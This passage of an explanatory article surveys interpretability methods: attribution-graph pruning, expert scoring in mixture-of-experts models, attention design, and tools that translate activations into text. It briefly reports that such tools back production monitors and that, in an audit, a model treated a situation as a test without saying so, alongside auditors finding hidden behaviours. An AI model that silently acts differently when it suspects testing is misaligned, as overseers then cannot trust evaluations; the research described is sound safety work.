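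Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe what the heads do as a short program. Names such as "item number" were accurate only to a first approximation, and the program couldn't be used to predict how the heads would treat labels like 1, 2, C and D. Scoring the heads had taken one run per question, but interpreting them took a great deal of manual work and was still incomplete, even for the clearest group.

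### Attribution graphs in Anthropic's models

Later work has moved to finer units and larger models. Han and colleagues applied gradient scores to single neurons in models with up to 123 billion parameters. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out a method for connecting learned features in attribution graphs. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

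For a single prompt, they hold the attention weights and scale factors at their recorded values, which makes the effect of one active feature on another a fixed number. The graph has a node for each active feature, each input token and each likely next word. It is usually far too large to read, so pruning is the filter that makes it usable:

1. Take the absolute value of every connection and divide it by the total entering the same node. Call the resulting table $A$.
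2. Add up the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths:
$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$
3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence on the output.
4. Among the connections that remain, keep those that account for 98% of it.

If feature P supplies half of what enters feature Q, and Q supplies 40% of what enters the output, P's influence on the output through Q is 0.2. Features that affect the output only through other features can therefore pass the filter, unlike the content gatherers in Chinchilla, which direct scores missed. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

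Part of the computation is unexplained even before pruning. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the graph includes an error node for the difference at each layer and token. An error node can have a large influence on the answer, but it has no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. The graph also can't show why a head attended where it did, because the attention weights are fixed. It would show L24 H18 passing on information, but not how that information redirected the correct-letter heads.

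The best-known application, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose parameter count Anthropic hasn't published. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which confirmed that the real model used that step. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

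### Scoring experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer a ready-made unit between a neuron and a layer. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how strongly expert $i$ acts on a token $x$ as

$$g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $g_i$ is the router's weight for the expert and $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output. The router's weight alone can mislead, because a selected expert may output almost nothing. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.5 scores 0.3, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 4 scores 0.8. This score measures the size of the change to the residual stream, whether or not the change affects the answer. To measure an expert's contribution to a particular word, Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution.

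In one study, researchers interpreted every expert in 14 layers across three models instead of drawing up a shortlist. The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 30 billion parameters. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages with the highest scores and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the expert. Most descriptions had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Many experts had narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or responding to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

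To test whether the descriptions also predicted effects on the output, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, the smallest of the three models, and checked the sentences by hand. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should act at the last "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer by contribution to the target word. But OLMoE's router selects only eight of 64 experts per token, so ranking in the top eight may show little more than that the expert was selected. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected by chance. The descriptions seem to predict well when an expert will be active, but the evidence that they predict its effect is weaker, especially since this test didn't remove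 any experts.

Herbst and colleagues also tested individual neurons inside the experts on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming terms. A single neuron from the best expert usually identified a concept better than a single neuron from the best ordinary MLP layer, and the advantage was greatest in models whose routers select the smallest share of experts. Some of this advantage may come from the search, because a model with thousands of experts provides many more chances to find a good neuron. The tests included Mixtral-8x7B, which is larger than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but not the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, because of memory limits.

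### Attention design and concentration

In OPT-66B and Chinchilla, every attention head has its own keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), whether a model uses standard or grouped-query attention predicts how concentrated a mechanism is better than the model's size does. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It used facts that all three models in a family knew, removed attention heads one after another, and counted how many removals destroyed 80% of the model's performance. The table leaves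 out the smallest model of each family.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than the gap between sizes within a family. But the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

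The head counts for the two models may not be comparable. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses grouped-query attention, with six query heads sharing each key-value head, so removing one key-value head disrupts all six. If all six removals in the copying task were key-value heads, they disrupted up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The mechanism would then look smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B partly because each removal disrupts more query heads.

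Another concern is that in both of the larger Qwen models, the top head for names and the top head for facts were in the first layer. Removing attention in that layer cut factual accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Every later layer builds on the first, so the removal could be damaging the model generally instead of revealing a mechanism for names or facts. Venkatesh's control, removing a head from a middle layer, did no harm, but it doesn't rule this out. A better check would be to measure how the same first-layer removal affects the model's performance on unrelated text.

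The choice of prompts also had a large effect on Pythia-6.9B, whose count fell from 93 to 4 when Venkatesh tested it on all the facts it knew instead of the shared ones. In the Qwen models, the counts and top heads stayed the same for both sets of facts. The study is a good reason to control for attention design when comparing models. But it covered only two model families and no model above 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence that current frontier models have concentrated mechanisms.

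### From full explanation to reading activity as text

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was now concentrating on work that could help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and the team has found it more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses translation tools of this kind as the basis for monitors in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

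Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Investigators need to find out why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was representing internally when it acted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

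One way to turn activity into text is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a residual stream vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

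$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}, \qquad \text{with } \hat{h} \text{ as close to } h \text{ as possible.}$$

The largest model in the study was probably Claude Opus 4.6, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. In a pre-release audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods, which matters because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

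A tool of this kind bypasses the component filter because it describes the residual stream as a whole, without scoring the components that wrote to it. The researcher still has to choose which vectors to read, since an 80-layer model produces about 82,000 of them on a 1,024-token prompt. A description also doesn't show which component supplied the information or whether later layers used it. Someone who wants to trace a bad decision to its source will probably still need importance scores and patching, perhaps starting from something they found in the description.

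At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They partly reversed the usual order of scoring components before interpreting them. They started from automated descriptions of the neurons, the passages that activated them most strongly and the concepts they promoted, then had an AI agent or a simple search pick the relevant neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training.

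Saving human time is a weaker reason to filter if software can describe every neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers at Goodfire can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could study single neurons even in the largest models, without a learned dictionary and its reconstruction error. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and some of the clearest evidence comes from image models, where changes to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Even describing every neuron wouldn't show which ones mattered for a particular answer, so a researcher would still need to measure their effects on that prompt.
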